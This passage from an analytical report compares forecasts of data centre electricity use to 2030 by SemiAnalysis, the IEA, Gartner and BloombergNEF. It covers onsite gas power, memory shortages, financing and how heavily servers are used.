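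Many developers have responded by planning onsite power, which is electricity generated at the data centre, usually from natural gas. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW site into operation in 122 days. According to Currence, projects that rely wholly or partly on onsite generation make up less than a tenth of those announced but account for nearly half of the announced capacity. Most of that capacity is still only planned. The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of US onsite gas projects had begun clearing land or building, and the grid still serves most US data centres.

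Onsite power also has delays. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on gas needs 30-70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load, and gas turbines are in short supply.

A campus that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle in New Mexico has had trouble with both permits and gas supply. Its developers applied to build two gas plants, each just under the pollution threshold for stricter permits. State regulators found that the plants could emit far more than the applications allowed for. In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less but still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused in March to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. In June, Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues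 expect no power there until 2029.

People disagree about how much the power crunch has limited AI. Gartner says that power availability now constrains AI capacity. Epoch AI's researchers argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Ostrovsky's reason is that electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can usually pay for power, even at a high price.

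SemiAnalysis has changed its view of the main limit on AI. The subtitle of its March 2024 report described AI's ambitions as "Limited By Datacenters Not Chips". In 2026, it wrote that hyperscalers would spend even more if they could get enough advanced processors and memory, and that the industry was "now firmly in the silicon shortage phase". By October, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel were less definite, saying that chips might become the tightest constraint in 2027-28. The power shortage has mostly made data centres slower and more expensive to build, and it didn't stop world capacity from getting close to the forecast.

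## The 2030 forecast against later estimates

SemiAnalysis's 4.5% comes to about 1,500 TWh of electricity in 2030. The IEA's latest forecast is about 1,000 TWh, or 3% of world consumption. Most other forecasts are also lower than SemiAnalysis's, but its own newer estimates of construction would put data centres at 4.5% or more.

### Converting 4.5% into terawatt-hours

Patel and colleagues didn't give a total for world electricity in 2030, but the 24% worst case they rejected implies about 33,000 TWh. Their 4.5% forecast would then be about 1,490 TWh.

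A current projection gives nearly the same answer. The IEA projects in *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* that the world will consume 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 28,200 TWh in 2025. SemiAnalysis's percentage is a share of generation, which is larger than consumption because power stations use some of their own output and more is lost on the grid. The IEA estimates in *Energy supply for AI* that it took 460 TWh of generation to supply data centres in 2024, when they consumed about 415 TWh. If the rest of the world's electricity has similar losses, generation in 2030 will be about 37,000 TWh. SemiAnalysis's 4.5% would then be about 1,680 TWh, of which about 1,510 TWh would reach the data centres.

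If Patel and colleagues instead meant to compare data centres' consumption with the world's generation, data centres would have to consume the full 1,680 TWh. Reaching even the lower figure would require consumption to grow by about 25% a year from 2025, compared with 17% in 2025.

### The IEA's estimates

The IEA published its first full study of AI and electricity in April 2025. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres consumed about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects that they will consume 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3%.

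The IEA starts from server shipments, as it does for capacity, and estimates the average power that each type of server draws:

average draw = idle draw + share of computing capacity in use × (maximum draw − idle draw)

A server that draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 8 at full load would average 5 kilowatts at half load. The IEA then adds storage and network equipment and multiplies the total by a PUE for each type of data centre. It borrows many of its operating assumptions from estimates for the United States, so its world total partly depends on American servers being typical.

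The IEA also has three alternative cases, which it updated in April 2026. Lift-Off assumes faster adoption of AI and fewer supply problems, High Efficiency assumes the same demand for computing but less electricity for each task, and Headwinds assumes slower adoption and more delays.

| Case | 2030, April 2026 estimate | 2035, April 2026 estimate | 2035, April 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh | about 1,200 TWh |
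| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh | over 1,700 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | 942 TWh | about 700 TWh |

In the IEA's original Lift-Off case, its most extreme, data centres would use 4.4% of the world's electricity in 2035. SemiAnalysis expected them to use about the same share in 2030.

The 2026 update barely changed the main forecast. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that consumption rose by 17% to 485 TWh in 2025 and rounds the 2030 figure to 950 TWh. The IEA cut the 2030 figure in its Lift-Off case from about 1,250 TWh to 1,008 TWh. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by a peer reviewer of the 2025 study, this was the only significant revision. The IEA thought shortages of equipment and grid connections had made very fast growth before 2030 less likely, though it saw more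 room for growth afterwards.

In November 2026, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* raised the forecast slightly. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports consumption of about 1,000 TWh by 2030, double the current level. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the figure to the Stated Policies Scenario, one of the IEA's standard scenarios. The new figure is as high as April's Lift-Off case, although rounding may account for some of the increase from 950 TWh. It is easy to confuse with the "over 1,000 TWh" in the April 2025 study, which was the generation needed to supply 945 TWh of consumption.

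The IEA's January 2024 forecast for 2026 seems to have been too high for data centres overall and too low for AI. Its base case was roughly 640 TWh, excluding cryptocurrency. If consumption grows as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, it will reach about 567 TWh, almost exactly what Gartner expects, and the IEA's total would be about 13% too high. The IEA was about right to forecast growth of 16% a year, but that growth came roughly a year later than it expected. It had estimated data centre consumption at 350 TWh in 2022 and now estimates only 360 TWh in 2023. Cryptocurrency probably doesn't explain the error, because the IEA's *Energy and AI* puts mining at 125 TWh in 2023, close to the path the agency had forecast.

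Patel and colleagues were right that the IEA's figure of 90 TWh for AI was much too low, though the IEA had offered it as a minimum. Gartner's estimate for AI servers in 2026 is 175 TWh, about twice as much, and it excludes cooling.

### Higher forecasts

Gartner expects data centres to use about 1,200 TWh in 2030, or about 3.6% of world electricity consumption. That is a fifth more than the IEA's latest figure.

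BloombergNEF's forecast for the United States has risen much faster. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reports that in July 2026 the firm forecast 194 GW of demand in 2035, 83% more than it had forecast seven months earlier and about two and a half times its April 2025 forecast. The 194 GW is probably peak demand or capacity, because James gives the data centres' share of US power as 20%. A constant draw of 194 GW would use 1,700 TWh a year, about a third of US consumption in 2035 if consumption keeps growing at the rate the IEA expects to 2030. But even 20% would be about 1,000 TWh, nearly as much as the IEA's Base case projects for data centres worldwide that year. BloombergNEF's forecast has changed so much in 15 months that it could easily change again, in either direction.

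SemiAnalysis's construction forecasts are the highest. In June 2026, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that US additions would rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. These appear to be yearly additions, because they also expect the market for onsite power equipment at data centres to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. In October, Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the world would add 50 GW in 2027.

Neither article converts these figures into a share of world electricity, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that the world has 96 GW of critical IT power at the end of 2026, and that US additions grow at a steady percentage rate from 21 GW to 84 GW. Of the 50 GW added worldwide in 2027, the US would then account for about 30 GW and other countries for 20 GW. If other countries continue to add 20 GW a year, world additions would reach 104 GW in 2030. Suppose also that the additions include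 cooling, at a PUE of 1.3, and that no old data centres close.

Electricity use then depends on how heavily operators use the equipment. The IEA's Base case implies 5.4 TWh a year for each gigawatt of IT equipment in 2030, while SemiAnalysis's H100 example implies 8.76 TWh. The table below applies both figures to the average capacity during 2030, and includes two slower rates of construction for comparison.

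| World additions each year, 2027-2030 | Electricity in 2030 at the IEA's rate | Electricity in 2030 at the H100 example's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 890 TWh (2.6% of world consumption) | 1,430 TWh (4.2%) |
| 50 GW | 1,250 TWh (3.7%) | 2,020 TWh (5.8%) |
| 50 GW, rising to 104 GW | 1,540 TWh (4.5%) | 2,490 TWh (7.1%) |

SemiAnalysis's new path reaches the 4.5% it forecast in 2024 even at the IEA's low rate and exceeds it at any higher rate, so the firm now seems to expect more than it did then. If the firm's gigawatt figures exclude cooling, the lowest result is above 5%. If construction instead stays at 50 GW a year, data centres would reach 4.5% only if their equipment drew about 60% of its critical IT power on average.

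### The dispute over 2027

Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter thinks SemiAnalysis's construction forecast is far too high. On the All-In Podcast, he showed its data, which then had 43 GW of additions in 2027, and said his hunch was that only about 25 GW would be added.

Ontiveros and colleagues replied with pictures of 40 campuses due to open in 2027, with a combined capacity of more than 24 GW. Most were more than half finished and already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. The group added that several hundred other sites were at an advanced stage, and that customers had signed just under $1 trillion of binding data centre leases so far in 2026.

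This is a strong reply on buildings. The 40 campuses alone would almost reach Gerstner's total, and if a quarter of their capacity opened late, the other sites would need to supply only 7 GW to reach it. Reaching 50 GW is harder because it requires another 26 GW from sites that the free part of the article doesn't identify.

Gerstner may be more accurate about working AI servers. The IEA cites analysts who estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need, can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. SemiAnalysis's 50 GW of data centres would leave about 38 GW for IT equipment after cooling. Ordinary servers and storage could use some of the remaining capacity, but part of it might go unused until memory makers expand production.

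### The case for lower use

Jonathan Koomey, whose earlier studies of data centres the IEA uses in its model, warned in 2024 against assuming that a boom would continue. Efficiency gains had kept data centres' electricity use nearly flat before and could do so again.

Growth in data centre consumption has slowed before. In the United States, consumption almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, and people worried that it would keep growing out of control. But according to the IEA, world consumption grew by only 3% a year from 2005 to 2015, while internet traffic and the numbers of mobile broadband subscriptions and social media accounts grew by more than 25% a year. Growth then picked up to 10% a year between 2015 and 2024. If it fell back to 3% after 2026, data centres would use only about 640 TWh in 2030, less than in any of the IEA's cases.

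Some of the earlier savings would be hard to repeat. The best hyperscale data centres already have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, and it can't go below 1.0. The IEA expects the world average to fall from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030, which would save about 7% of data centres' electricity. The performance per watt of leading AI chips has been improving by 30-40% a year, but those gains are gradually slowing.

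Software has improved much faster. The IEA finds that, together with better hardware, it has recently cut the energy needed for each AI task by at least a factor of ten every year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. If the energy per task fell tenfold, the data centres must have done roughly 15 times as many tasks of the same difficulty. The major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. People also gave AI harder tasks. In the IEA's rough comparison, the chips use about 0.05 watt-hours to produce text with a medium-sized model, and about 50 watt-hours when an AI agent reasons through a task in several steps. Even if the energy per task fell tenfold every year, it would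 be three years before the agent's task used as little energy as the simple one does today.

Efficiency can also increase demand by making AI cheaper. While chips are scarce, a company that halves the energy per task will probably use the same chips to do twice as many tasks, and its electricity bill will hardly change. Efficiency would reduce total electricity use if customers ran out of new work for AI and companies ordered fewer chips, but there was little sign of that in 2026. The IEA's High Efficiency case, which assumes smaller models and more computing on users' own devices, lowers consumption in 2030 by only 8%.

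### What divides the forecasts

The forecasters mostly agree that companies want far more computing power, but they disagree about how quickly suppliers can provide it. In the IEA's Base case, installed capacity including cooling rises from 114 GW in 2025 to 226 GW in 2030, an increase of about 22 GW a year. SemiAnalysis expects an increase more than twice that size in 2027.

Memory could be the tightest limit at first. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027, and each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027, but more supply should arrive well before 2030.

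Power shortages may take longer to fix. Gas turbines can take about five years to arrive and grid connections five to ten, so some projects that apply now won't have grid power by 2030. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, describes grids, not chips, as the real bottleneck. SemiAnalysis expects developers to bypass the grid, with onsite power supplying well over half of new US data centres from 2028. The IEA is much more cautious and expects 15-27 GW of onsite gas power to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

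Finance might limit growth even if the equipment is available. An advanced AI data centre can cost $40,000-50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips. At that price, the 84 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2030 would cost $3.4-4.2 trillion. The IEA's Base case requires about $3.9 trillion worldwide over five years. Large cloud companies planned to spend $715 billion in 2026, which would use almost all the cash from their operations. Much of the extra money would therefore have to come from lenders and investors, whose willingness to provide it depends on how fast AI revenue grows. SemiAnalysis expects the demand for capital to raise interest rates.

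The other major disagreement is about how heavily operators will use their equipment. The IEA assumes that equipment will draw 48% of its rated power on average in 2030, about the same as now, while SemiAnalysis used 80% for its H100 AI cluster. This difference could account for the gap between 945 TWh and 1,500 TWh without any extra construction. The IEA's Base case has 174 GW of IT equipment in 2030, and if all of it ran like the H100 cluster, it would use about 1,520 TWh, or 4.5% of the world's electricity.

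The average is unlikely to get that high, because many servers will still do ordinary work and many AI servers will have quiet periods. But it could rise above 48% as AI makes up more of the total, especially if agents keep chips busy when no user is waiting. Companies publish little about how much power their servers draw, and the IEA has called for more systematic disclosure.
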